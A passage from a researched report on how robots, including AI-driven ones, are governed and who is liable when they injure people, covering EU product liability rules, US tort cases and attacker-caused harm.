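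Most of this concerns jobs, but the reports could also help with security. They would list the site, the system and model version, the provider and the integrator. If they also listed firmware versions, a regulator could have used them in August 2026 to find and warn the sites with vulnerable G1 humanoids. The same list would also help an attacker. Liu suggests access controls and aggregated figures to protect commercial and worker data, but a regulator can't use aggregated figures to warn a particular warehouse.

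None of the proposals binds anyone by itself, and they differ considerably in how someone would check compliance.

| Proposal | Who bears the duty | When it applies | Does it bind anyone? | How compliance would be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles, 2010 | Designers, builders and users, with a legally responsible person for each robot | Design and use | No | Possibly a register |
| 陆 and colleagues | Mainly designers and developers; lawmakers would settle liability | Whole life cycle, starting at design | No | Common standards and a testing platform, still to be built |
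| Perlo and colleagues | Manufacturers and developers, plus a designated party for fully autonomous robots | Mainly before deployment | No, but they want legislation | Safety tests, certification and audits |
| Liu | Each company in the stack, in proportion to its control | Mainly during deployment | No, but Liu wants mandatory rules | Regular reports, auditable data and outside verification |
| 陈 and colleagues | Whoever actually decides or controls | From choosing a supplier to ending the contract | The advice does not; the Chinese laws behind it do | Six registers, logs and periodic reviews |
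| AI Alliance Russia | Developers, manufacturers, users and owners | Whole life cycle, civilian robots only | No, it is voluntary | No specific test; it suggests a rating system for companies |

### One answerable party or shared duties?

Perlo and colleagues want policymakers to define a legal entity for robots similar to the Authorised Self-Driving Entity in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. This is a company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, that takes on legal liability in the driver's place while a car drives itself.

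The advantage is that an injured person or a regulator knows where to start. When several companies have built a robot, each may honestly say that it understands only its own part, and an injured worker is in no position to work out which part failed. 陈, 原 and 李 note that perhaps no single party understands how the whole system runs. *机器人出事故谁担责？* (胡, 2026) reports a similar point from Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD, who spoke at a summit in Wuzhen in November 2026. Zhu said that a traditional product may have just one control system, which is fairly easy to verify, while a robot combines complex hardware and AI from different companies, so a defect is hard to find.

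But the party chosen to bear responsibility may be the wrong one. German law makes the keeper of a highly automated car, roughly its owner, strictly liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues object that this overlooks the relationships between the original manufacturer, the company that updates the software, the operator and the owner. A care home held liable for every flaw in its robots' cloud service, for example, could pay for the damage but could not repair the service. At Wuzhen, the internet pioneer Nii Quaynor said that responsibility should not get lost in a complicated supply chain or simply be pushed onto the person nearest the machine.

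The two approaches can be combined. One named company could receive claims and incident reports, then recover money from whichever company had control, while every company kept its own duty to prevent harm. The named company would need enough money to pay claims and a right to see the others' records, or it could do little more than receive claims and reports. Choosing this company is also harder for robots than for cars. Perlo and colleagues observe that the British roles built on a long history of vehicle regulation, which a home-care robot doesn't have. The new entity for cars also had a driver to replace, and it is less obvious whom a home robot replaces.

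### Approval before sale or correction afterwards?

The main argument for approval before sale is that some injuries can't be undone. Ono, the founder of a Japanese company, writes in the opinion article *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI* that a company can roll back a bad recommendation, but failures in physical settings "cannot simply be patched after the fact". 李 and 陈 (2025) apply the same precaution to privacy in *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理*. They would require an assessment of a robot's algorithms and a data-protection certificate before it enters the market. Quaynor wants companies to assess the risks, the possible victims and the precautions before they deploy a robot.

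An approval process could have caught some of the known flaws. An examiner with two vacuum cleaners and one credential could have found the mistake at DJI or SharkNinja in an afternoon, if the test had covered the cloud service.

The argument for correcting problems once robots are in use is that a certificate covers a machine only as it was on the day of the test, before later updates and newly found weaknesses. Examiners also cannot test every situation. Perlo and colleagues explain that repeatable, exhaustive tests are poorly suited to robots in busy, changing environments, so engineers increasingly rely on statistics and repeated demonstrations of safe behaviour. They found few benchmarks for such robots, and they think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate these machines. A poor test could delay good products and give buyers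 false confidence in bad ones.

Supporters of approval can answer that correction has a mediocre record, as SharkNinja's slow repair and the shortage of confirmed fixes for robots suggest. Perlo and colleagues consider whether market pressure could make robots safer, since a company can market safety much as Apple markets privacy, but they suspect that companies would often put selling quickly first. Liu Dian of Fudan University and colleagues, cited in 法治网's *【法治舆情】筑牢具身智能安全发展法治根基* (2026), say that companies in this young market focus on functions and costs and treat security spending as "non-essential".

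A robot evidently needs both, and the harder problem is deciding which changes call for a new approval. 陈, 原 and 李 advise companies to reassess a robot whenever a model, plug-in or control setting changes materially, and not to let automatic updates bypass the approval of high-risk functions. They also want updates to be signed, released in stages and reversible. But if attackers are already using a flaw like the one in the G1, every week of reassessment gives them another week to get in. A patch that only adds a missing login check should be able to go out at once and be reviewed afterwards, while a new movement model should wait for review. Manufacturers will sometimes put both kinds of change into one update, and a rule could reasonably require them to release the two separately.

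Neither kind of check would have saved Regina Elsea at the Alabama car-parts factory, where the robot worked as designed. Ono's scheme comes closer to addressing that case. Under it, executives decide which decisions an algorithm may never make, engineers define stop rules and safe states, and frontline workers have clear authority to override the machine without being penalised. Overrides reduce production, which is probably why the workers' right to use them has to be written down.

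### Robot-specific rules or existing law?

Quaynor thinks current laws and safety mechanisms are not enough and wants a dedicated risk framework for embodied AI and autonomous systems. Liu Dian and colleagues are more cautious, writing that China still has to clarify how its cybersecurity and data-security laws apply to embodied AI, and that specific clauses on physical interaction are still being explored.

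The best argument for new rules is that the old ones are based on assumptions that no longer hold. Machinery rules were written for equipment that becomes safe when it stops. Zhu said that many humanoids have no emergency stop button because a person who ran up to press one would be in more danger if the robot fell. Privacy law tends to depend on telling people about data collection and asking for their consent, which is difficult for a robot that films everyone it passes in a corridor. Perlo and colleagues also cite Article 22 of the European Union's data-protection law, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means and provides for a human to intervene. It is unclear how anyone would appeal to that human during a physical encounter with a robot.

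Yet the same researchers conclude that it would be "misguided for policymakers to reinvent the policy wheel" and would instead fill the gaps in existing rules for robots, automated vehicles and AI agents. They already find the overlap between the European Union's AI and machinery laws confusing, and a third law could make it worse. Liu and Liu also combine existing safeguards for AI, medical devices and robotics, and explicitly decline to propose a separate regime. After comparing the main laws and standards, Liu similarly concludes that there are plenty of rules, but they work separately and need to be connected.

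A special law would also have to define what it covers. Araiza-Illan and colleagues note that "robot" has no universally agreed definition, and many robots use no AI. A law confined to embodied AI would not have covered the conventional machine that killed Elsea. If the law covered every robot, it would apply the same rules to a welding arm and a humanoid carer, and would need so many exceptions that it might resemble the laws it was meant to replace.

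The recorded attacks mostly support relying on existing law. The vacuum cleaners and the Vision 60 lacked checks on logins and permissions, and a general law on the security of connected products can prohibit such flaws without mentioning robots. Supporters of special rules can fairly reply that such a law would not specify how a humanoid should stop while holding a patient. Making the underlying language model safer would not solve this either, as Perlo and colleagues point out to sceptics who regard the risks of robots as merely the risks of language models. But fairly few rules of this kind are missing. They concern how a balancing machine reaches a safe state, who is responsible for a robot that acts without an operator, and which updates require a new assessment. Technical standards and amendments could cover most of them.

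Existing law may go unenforced because no regulator is clearly responsible for applying it to robots. A robot in a care home could be the responsibility of the machinery inspector, the medical-device regulator, the data-protection authority or the cybersecurity agency, and each might assume that another was dealing with it. Perlo and colleagues treat the choice of regulator as one of the basic open questions. A new law could give one authority the job. A government could also appoint a lead authority under existing laws, which would be quicker, but that authority would still need staff who know how to test a robot.

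## Who is liable when a robot malfunctions and hurts someone?

To get their hospital bills paid, a person injured by a robot usually needs a legal claim against somebody who can pay. A regulator can fine a company or take its robot off the market, but neither compensates the injured person. If no attacker was involved, the possible defendants are the companies that made, supplied, installed and ran the robot.

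Suppose a firm operates a robot that carries parcels around the office building it rents. An integrator mapped the building and connected the robot to the lifts. One night the manufacturer installs a new version of the robot's movement model, which comes from a separate model provider. The old version stopped the robot whenever someone was standing in a narrow corridor. The new version steers the robot past them, and the next morning it miscalculates the gap between a visitor and a wall. The loaded robot, which weighs 60 kilograms, knocks her down and breaks her leg.

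### When is a robot defective?

In the European Union, the visitor's best claim would probably come under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability, so she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, how other connected products may affect it, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. An otherwise defective product is still defective if it carries a warning label. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

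The parties could still dispute whether a single misjudgement makes the robot defective. The manufacturer might point out that human couriers with trolleys also bump into people, and show that the new model has fewer collisions per thousand trips than the old one. The visitor could reply that people in a corridor expect a robot to wait for them. The Directive sets no accident rate above which a robot counts as defective, so judges will have to decide case by case.

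The 1985 rules did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether it was a product. The new rules treat software as a product, whether it runs on the robot, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription, so the visitor can base a claim on a faulty movement model just as she could on a faulty wheel. The main exception is free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If volunteers wrote the faulty middleware, she could not claim from them, but she could claim from the manufacturer that built it into a commercial robot.

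### Which company can she sue?

The manufacturer is the obvious party to hold liable. It is liable for the whole robot, including any defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. Because it controls the updates, it can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold. It could try to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, but this is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not by what the company knew. Driving the robot past people in corridors of different widths would probably have revealed this defect.

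The visitor could also sue the model provider, because the Directive treats AI developers as manufacturers and the model is a component of the robot. She may recover the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The provider has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or in the manufacturer's instructions, for example if the manufacturer mounted the camera lower than the provider had specified. Contract terms like Google's may affect how the companies split the cost, but they do not reduce the visitor's claim.

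The integrator is liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot outside the manufacturer's control and supplied it or put it into service. Mapping the building is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but fitting a parcel box that made the robot wider than the model was designed for might, if the manufacturer had not foreseen the change in its risk assessment and the change increased the danger. The integrator could still avoid liability by proving that the accident was unrelated to the box.

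The Directive often does not cover the operator. It uses the term "economic operators" for manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar businesses, not for organisations that merely use a robot. The firm in the office building would count as a manufacturer if it had built the robot for its own use, or had substantially modified it before putting it into service. Otherwise the visitor would have to rely on national negligence law to claim against the firm. She might show, for instance, that the firm had left the robot running after staff reported several near misses.

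Many robots come from outside the European Union, and suing a company in Shenzhen or California over a broken leg is seldom practical. The visitor can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union. If there is neither, she can claim from the company that stored and shipped the robot. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name a responsible company, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

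### What she can recover and how she can prove it

The broken leg counts as damage, as would a medically recognised psychological injury. Compensation covers all resulting financial losses, such as treatment and lost wages, and national governments may not cap it. Payment for pain and suffering depends on national law. She could also claim for a broken phone, unless she used it exclusively for work, and for private data lost with it. The 1985 rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the new rules remove this threshold. Purely economic losses and invasions of privacy do not count as damage by themselves. If the robot had only filmed her, she would have to rely on other laws.

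The evidence is harder to get because the companies hold most of it. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets during the case and require the company to present technical data in an understandable form. This is a considerable change in countries where claimants traditionally saw little of the other side's records. But only the defendant has this duty, so if the claimant sues just the manufacturer, national procedure decides whether she also gets the model provider's test results and the operator's corridor footage.

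According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, a delivery robot went through a red light in Tallinn, Estonia, on 26 October 2026. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and the city's transport company said up to nine passengers were injured when they fell. The company also alleged that the robot had left before the police arrived. Starship, which operated the robot, said its telemetry showed the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and waited for several minutes. An injured passenger could hardly check this account without Starship's data.

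Even with the records, the visitor may be unable to explain what went wrong inside a neural network. The Directive therefore lets a court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

| What the court accepts | What it then presumes | How this might arise with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The manufacturer withholds the robot's recording |
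| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The robot lacks a logging function that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect | The robot speeds up towards someone standing still |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this damage | The causal link | The robot misjudges widths, and it hit her in a narrow gap |
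| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Proof would require an account of how the model works internally |

The last of these is probably the most important for robots with AI models. The visitor would not have to explain why the model's complexity makes proof difficult, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. Records showing that the robot stopped for people in that corridor for six months, then hit someone the morning after an update, would help her a lot. Evidence that the manufacturer withdrew the update a week later would help less, because a newer version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

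### Where the new rules apply

The Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved this date from 9 December. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, even if they injure someone in 2030. An update that substantially modifies an older robot may bring it under the new rules, because the Directive's preamble treats the robot as newly supplied at the time of the modification.

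A directive also needs national legislation before an injured person can rely on it against a company. All 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs, and many will be late. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve more states had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

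If the visitor breaks her leg in a country that has missed the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. She might have a claim against the state for its delay, though getting compensation that way is slow. Laws will also differ somewhat among countries that meet the deadline. Finland does not let companies argue in their defense that a defect was undiscoverable, and Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make the presumption for difficult cases easier to obtain.

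### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims against the operator. It dealt with fault rather than defects. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. The visitor would still have had to prove that the operator broke a relevant duty of care, but the court could then, in some circumstances, have presumed that this fault led to what the AI system did.

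The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify European law and make the economy more competitive. The European Parliament argued about it again in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

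Kokalari's answer does not help the visitor much, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not create a right to compensation. But the withdrawal matters less for physical injuries than the Socialists and Greens suggest, because the product liability rules already cover a broken leg if the robot was defective. The withdrawn proposal would have mattered more when the robot worked properly but the operator used it badly, or when an AI system caused a harm that those rules exclude, such as discrimination.

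### American law

In the United States, the visitor's claim would depend mainly on state law. For a design defect, many states require her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In others, the test is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The old version of the movement model could greatly help her case, since it was a working alternative that stopped for people. The manufacturer might answer that robots block fire exits and cause other accidents when they stop constantly.

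She could also argue that the manufacturer failed to warn the operator that the robot would now pass people at close range. She would generally have to show that a proper warning would have made a difference, perhaps because the operator would have kept the robot out of narrow corridors. She would normally have to prove negligence to hold the operator or the integrator liable. The model provider might argue that its model is not a product, a question American courts have not settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over Character.AI's chatbot app go ahead, but the ruling came early in the case and concerned a very different kind of system.

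If the robot had hit one of the operator's own employees, workers' compensation would normally apply, which pays for treatment and part of the lost wages without proof of fault. In exchange, the employee usually can't sue the employer and isn't compensated for pain and suffering under this insurance. The employee can still sue an outside manufacturer or integrator, and so has a reason to focus on the machine even if the employer's working practices were mostly to blame.

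Trudy Perez has sued Starship over a similar accident. Perez was 73 and working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in the autumn of 2023 when a delivery robot crossed in front of her. She walked behind it, and it reversed and knocked her down, according to the lawsuit described in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The university police recorded that the robot drove off and then reversed a second time. Their officer noted a cut on her arm, and doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, according to the lawsuit. Perez alleges that Starship failed to operate the robot safely.

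No court has ruled on these allegations, and Starship may dispute whether the fall caused the fracture. But Perez has a more obvious defendant than the visitor in the office building, because Starship both makes and operates its robots. The police also obtained the robot's video from the company. When several companies are involved, claimants tend to name more than one. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot struck him plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company.

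### Does unpredictability remove fault?

Negligence claims rest on the assumption that somebody could have known better. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this assumption fails for machines that learn. He argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A learning machine changes its own rules with experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully do either. In his view, blaming them would be unjust, and the machine can't take the blame. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where traditional ideas of responsibility leave nobody to blame.

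The delivery robot only partly fits this description. It squeezed past people because one company had trained a new model and another chose to install it on a particular night, not because it had taught itself to do so while working in the building. Anyone who knew about the change could have predicted that the robot might pass somebody too closely, even though nobody could have predicted that it would hit this visitor. In negligence law, it is enough that people could have foreseen that kind of harm, if not the exact accident, and that reasonable care would have reduced the risk. Here, reasonable care might have meant testing the model in narrow corridors, updating a few robots first, and having the safety controller enforce a minimum distance regardless of the model's commands.

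The Tallinn accident supports the same objection. Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. All three are ordinary features of a city street that a tester could look for, though this doesn't prove that Starship was careless.

Matthias's argument is more convincing for a robot that keeps learning after its sale, or for an accident that happens even though every company tested carefully. In such cases, there may be nobody who deserves blame. Strict liability can still make a company pay, which is reasonable because the company earns money from the risk and can insure against it. The prospect of paying may also encourage prevention. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer KYMA interviewed about the Perez case, expects companies to make their products safer if they could otherwise lose a lot of money.

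But a company can be liable to pay without being at fault. John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) argues that people who suffer harm often look for a wrongdoer to punish, and that autonomous robots may leave them without a suitable one, even if an insurer compensates them. They may not get an explanation either, because companies can settle a claim privately before a court sees the logs. Strict product liability doesn't guarantee compensation. If the judge finds that the robot was as safe as the public could expect, and the operator took reasonable care, the visitor is left with whatever her health insurance and social security cover.

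### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite danger is that someone gets blame they mostly don't deserve. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and the company behind it, even when the operator had very little control over what happened.

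In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and federal investigators criticised its safety procedures. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But she was the only person convicted, even though Uber had designed a system that relied on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

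Delivery robots could create many jobs of this kind. Kolsrud told KYMA that Arizona requires a human to monitor them remotely. If the attendant for the office building is watching thirty robots and one closes a gap in half a second, the attendant has no realistic chance to intervene. The staff rota will still list the attendant by name as on duty. A fair investigation would examine what the attendant could see, how much warning there was, and whether pressing stop would have worked in time.

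### Robots as legal persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a more radical answer, which was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they cause. Legal personhood doesn't require feelings, since a company is also a legal person and can owe money. The visitor could claim from the robot, and the companies could dispute who was at fault among themselves.

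But a robot has no money unless somebody gives it some. If its owner put €5,000 into its account, a badly broken leg could use that up, and the companies might then use the robot like a shell company to avoid paying the rest. A law requiring the account to hold enough to cover serious injuries would amount to compulsory insurance, which doesn't require the robot to be a legal person. Personhood would not help with blame either, since a robot can't feel punished or apologise in any way that means much.

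More than 150 specialists objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter in 2018, arguing partly that the idea overestimated what robots could do. The Commission did not adopt it, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The 2017 resolution's suggestions of compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots have held up better.

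### One named company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach by making a company, the authorised self-driving entity, answer for how a self-driving car drives. The company must show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent. It can be fined or lose its authorisation if the car drives unsafely, and withholding important safety information from the regulator can be a crime. A rule like that would have been relevant to Cruise, whose reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

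The Act also generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, though they must take over when the car issues a valid request. This protection removes much of the risk that the person becomes a moral crumple zone. A car without such a person needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

Compensation comes through an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. In this respect the British scheme is more generous than the European Directive, under which the visitor could lose her case if a court considered the robot safe enough.

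Something similar could work for delivery robots. The manufacturer, which controls the updates, would answer to a regulator for how the robot moves. The operator would answer for supervising it, and compulsory insurance would pay for the visitor's broken leg. Arizona already requires at least $100,000 of cover for each delivery robot, according to Kolsrud, although a spinal fracture with lasting effects could cost much more. The insurer would have to pursue the model provider for a share of the money, which an insurer with lawyers and engineers is much better placed to do than an injured visitor.

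## Who is liable when an attacker caused the harm?

An attacker who steers a robot into someone is liable for the injury, but is often unknown, abroad or unable to pay. The injured person therefore needs to know whether the companies that made and ran the robot are also liable.

Suppose a warehouse uses a 400-kilogram robot to carry pallets. The robot's remote-control service can change its safety settings and accepts commands without a login from any device that can reach it over a network. A researcher has published this flaw. An intruder exploits it to switch off the robot's obstacle detection and drive the robot into a self-employed electrician working there, crushing his leg against a rack. The robot is recent enough for the European Union's new product liability rules to apply.

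### When a security flaw is a defect

Under Article 7(2)(f) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". The preamble adds that a vulnerability can make a product defective. Not every vulnerability does, because nearly all software has some and the test is still the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A heavy machine that accepts commands from anyone on its network would almost certainly fail that test, but one with a flaw that took an intelligence agency a year to find might pass.

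Under Article 13(1) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party if a defect in the product also caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Without this rule, a court might assign most of the blame to an intruder who will never pay. The 1985 directive had a similar provision but didn't mention hackers.

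### Four versions of the attack

The manufacturer's position is weakest if it had released no patch. Liability is strict, so it doesn't help that its engineers were working on one. Article 11(1)(e) offers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, but a researcher had already discovered this one. Even if the intruder had been the first to find it, a routine security test would have revealed a missing login.

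Liability is less obvious when a robot was secure when sold but became insecure later, for example because someone broke a trusted encryption method. Article 11(1)(c) normally protects a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes that protection if the defect is due to software, or to a lack of updates needed to maintain safety, and this is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that could have replaced the broken encryption and didn't would therefore be liable for the resulting harm. The Directive itself doesn't require anyone to supply updates. That duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, whose preamble describes the two laws as complementary (Prighter, *Recital 31*).

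Suppose the manufacturer had released a patch nine months earlier and the warehouse had ignored it. On the wording of Article 11, the manufacturer still could not use the defence for defects that arise after the sale, because the robot lacked a login from the start. The Directive's preamble suggests that a manufacturer should not be liable for harm caused by a missing security update if the owner failed to install it, but this too concerns defects that arise after the sale. A court might nevertheless decide that a robot with a free patch available was as safe as the public could expect, though no judgment has settled this yet.

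Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, and the preamble gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update. The electrician had no say over updates, so if the robot was defective, he can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. A warehouse owner who ignored the patch and was then hit by the robot might get much less. The electrician can also sue the warehouse for negligence under national law. A nine-month delay in installing the patch would look careless, but a court might excuse three days spent testing it. A manufacturer that could have installed the patch remotely would have a harder time blaming the warehouse.

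If support had ended, the manufacturer might argue that the robot was no longer under its control. Article 4(5)(b) defines control to include the ability to supply updates, directly or through a third party. A company that has only announced the end of support probably still has that ability. One that has lost the keys needed to sign updates may not, but lacking control would not help it much here, because the robot already had the flaw when it was sold. A court would also consider the robot's expected lifespan when deciding how much safety people could expect.

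The electrician loses his right to claim under the Directive ten years after that particular robot reached the market, unless he has already started proceedings (Article 17(1)). A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary security update does not. Once the period ends, he would probably have to show that the warehouse was negligent to keep using an old, unsupported robot on an open network. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, Article 8(5) allows but does not require governments to compensate victims through a special scheme.

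The manufacturer's position is strongest if it instructed customers to keep the robot on an isolated network and the warehouse connected it to the internet anyway. Article 7 requires the court to consider those instructions, but according to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The electrician could argue that technicians often expose equipment to the internet by mistake, and that a visitor with a laptop could have hijacked the robot even on the isolated network. The manufacturer could answer that it sold a professional machine for a protected site. If the court agreed with the manufacturer, the electrician would have no claim under the Directive and would depend on his negligence claim against the warehouse, which would be a good claim.

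### What the electrician must still prove

Under Article 10(1), the electrician has the same burden of proof as the visitor in the office building. His medical records prove the injury, and the published research helps to prove the defect. The causal link is harder to prove. If the intruder got in through a different service with a manager's stolen password, the missing login made no difference, and the manufacturer may not be liable.

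The Directive's presumptions can also help him. If the missing login broke a mandatory safety rule, he can rely on Article 10(2)(b) to establish the defect. He can then rely on Article 10(3) for the causal link, because a missing login can be expected to let a stranger drive the robot. The manufacturer might respond with records showing that the intruder got in another way.

He could also argue that the collision that crushed his leg was an obvious malfunction. That would create a presumption of defect under Article 10(2)(c), so he may not have to prove that there was an intruder. The manufacturer might reply that the robot correctly carried out the commands it received. That reply seems weak, but the Directive doesn't define "malfunction".

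The evidence he can demand from the manufacturer includes its own warnings to the authorities, which could be useful. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). But the warehouse probably has the network logs, and the Directive's disclosure duty normally doesn't cover the warehouse.

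### Does a crime break the chain in American law?

In the United States, the electrician would have an unusually simple argument about the robot's design, because requiring a login is a cheap and familiar alternative. The difficult questions are whether the manufacturer had a duty to protect him from a criminal and whether the crime was an intervening act that cut off the manufacturer's liability.

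The traditional starting point favours the manufacturer. A court opinion about landlords, reproduced in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, gives the rule that private citizens ordinarily have no duty to protect others from criminal attacks. The reasoning is that people can normally assume others will obey the law, and that holding them responsible for crimes they had no reason to expect would be unfair.

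The Supreme Court of California has approved an important exception from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. If a person's conduct is negligent because someone else is likely to act in a certain way, that act doesn't end the negligent person's liability, even if it is a crime. Omitting a login requirement is careless because an intruder might take advantage of it, so by this reasoning the intruder's crime shouldn't protect the manufacturer from liability.

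The closest recent cases concern Kia and Hyundai cars that lacked a common anti-theft device. The law firm Dechert recounts that thefts rose after teenagers began posting videos in late 2020 showing how to steal the cars. In *Moshi et al. v. Kia Motors Am., Inc., et al* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to let victims of crashes caused by thieves continue design-defect claims under Ohio law. According to Stites & Harbison's *Automakers Potentially Liable for Stolen Cars*, the majority judged foreseeability "through the eyes of a manufacturer", who should recognise risks that an ordinary person might miss. A jury could find that the companies should have known that stolen cars cause accidents.

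Judge Eric Murphy dissented. At the hearing, he had said that a thief was "a superseding cause that precludes liability", Courthouse News reported. The ruling allowed the victims to keep trying to prove their case, but did not find the carmakers liable.

In June 2025 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit (2025), asked New York's highest court whether the carmakers owed a duty of reasonable care to New York cities seeking compensation for harm linked to the thefts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024), written for the business side, argued that being able to foresee a crime does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. The argument has some merit, since a knife manufacturer can also foresee stabbings. But a robot manufacturer can quite easily block commands from strangers, while a knife manufacturer has no way to stop a murderer from using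 a kitchen knife. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as settled in April 2026, so New York's court seems never to have answered the question.

The robot manufacturer could argue that the car cases differ from this one in two ways. First, Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Confront Claims in Car Theft Casualty Lawsuits* (2025) reports that Judge Rachel Bloomekatz's majority opinion in the Ohio case relied on decades of data linking car theft to accidents, which had led to federal anti-theft standards. No comparable record exists of hackers injuring people with robots. Second, the thieves generally crashed by driving badly, whereas this intruder hit the electrician on purpose. The first argument is considerably weaker once the flaw has been published. After a researcher has shown the manufacturer that strangers can drive its robot, the manufacturer can probably foresee that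 one might do so, even without decades of data.

### Flaws that nobody has exploited

An owner whose vulnerable robot has not been attacked is much less likely to win. US federal courts hear only claims from people with a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In the Ninth Circuit's *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), car owners argued that weak computer security left them at risk of theft, injury or death, and that they had paid too much for their cars. They did not allege that anyone had hacked a car outside a controlled test. The court called the risk speculative. It also found no facts to support the claimed loss of value, such as recalls that had lowered prices or owners who had stopped using their cars. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

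The owners in *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* had a better example but still lost. In 2015 researchers remotely hacked a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* journalist was driving it. The manufacturer, FCA, recalled the affected vehicles and supplied a free patch, and regulators found that the patch had removed the flaw. According to Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), nobody successfully hacked another vehicle. Four owners sued on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased a vehicle with the same entertainment system. The case got further than *Cahen*, and both sides completed the exchange of evidence. But Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022) explains that the owners then offered no evidence that the vulnerability had harmed them, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

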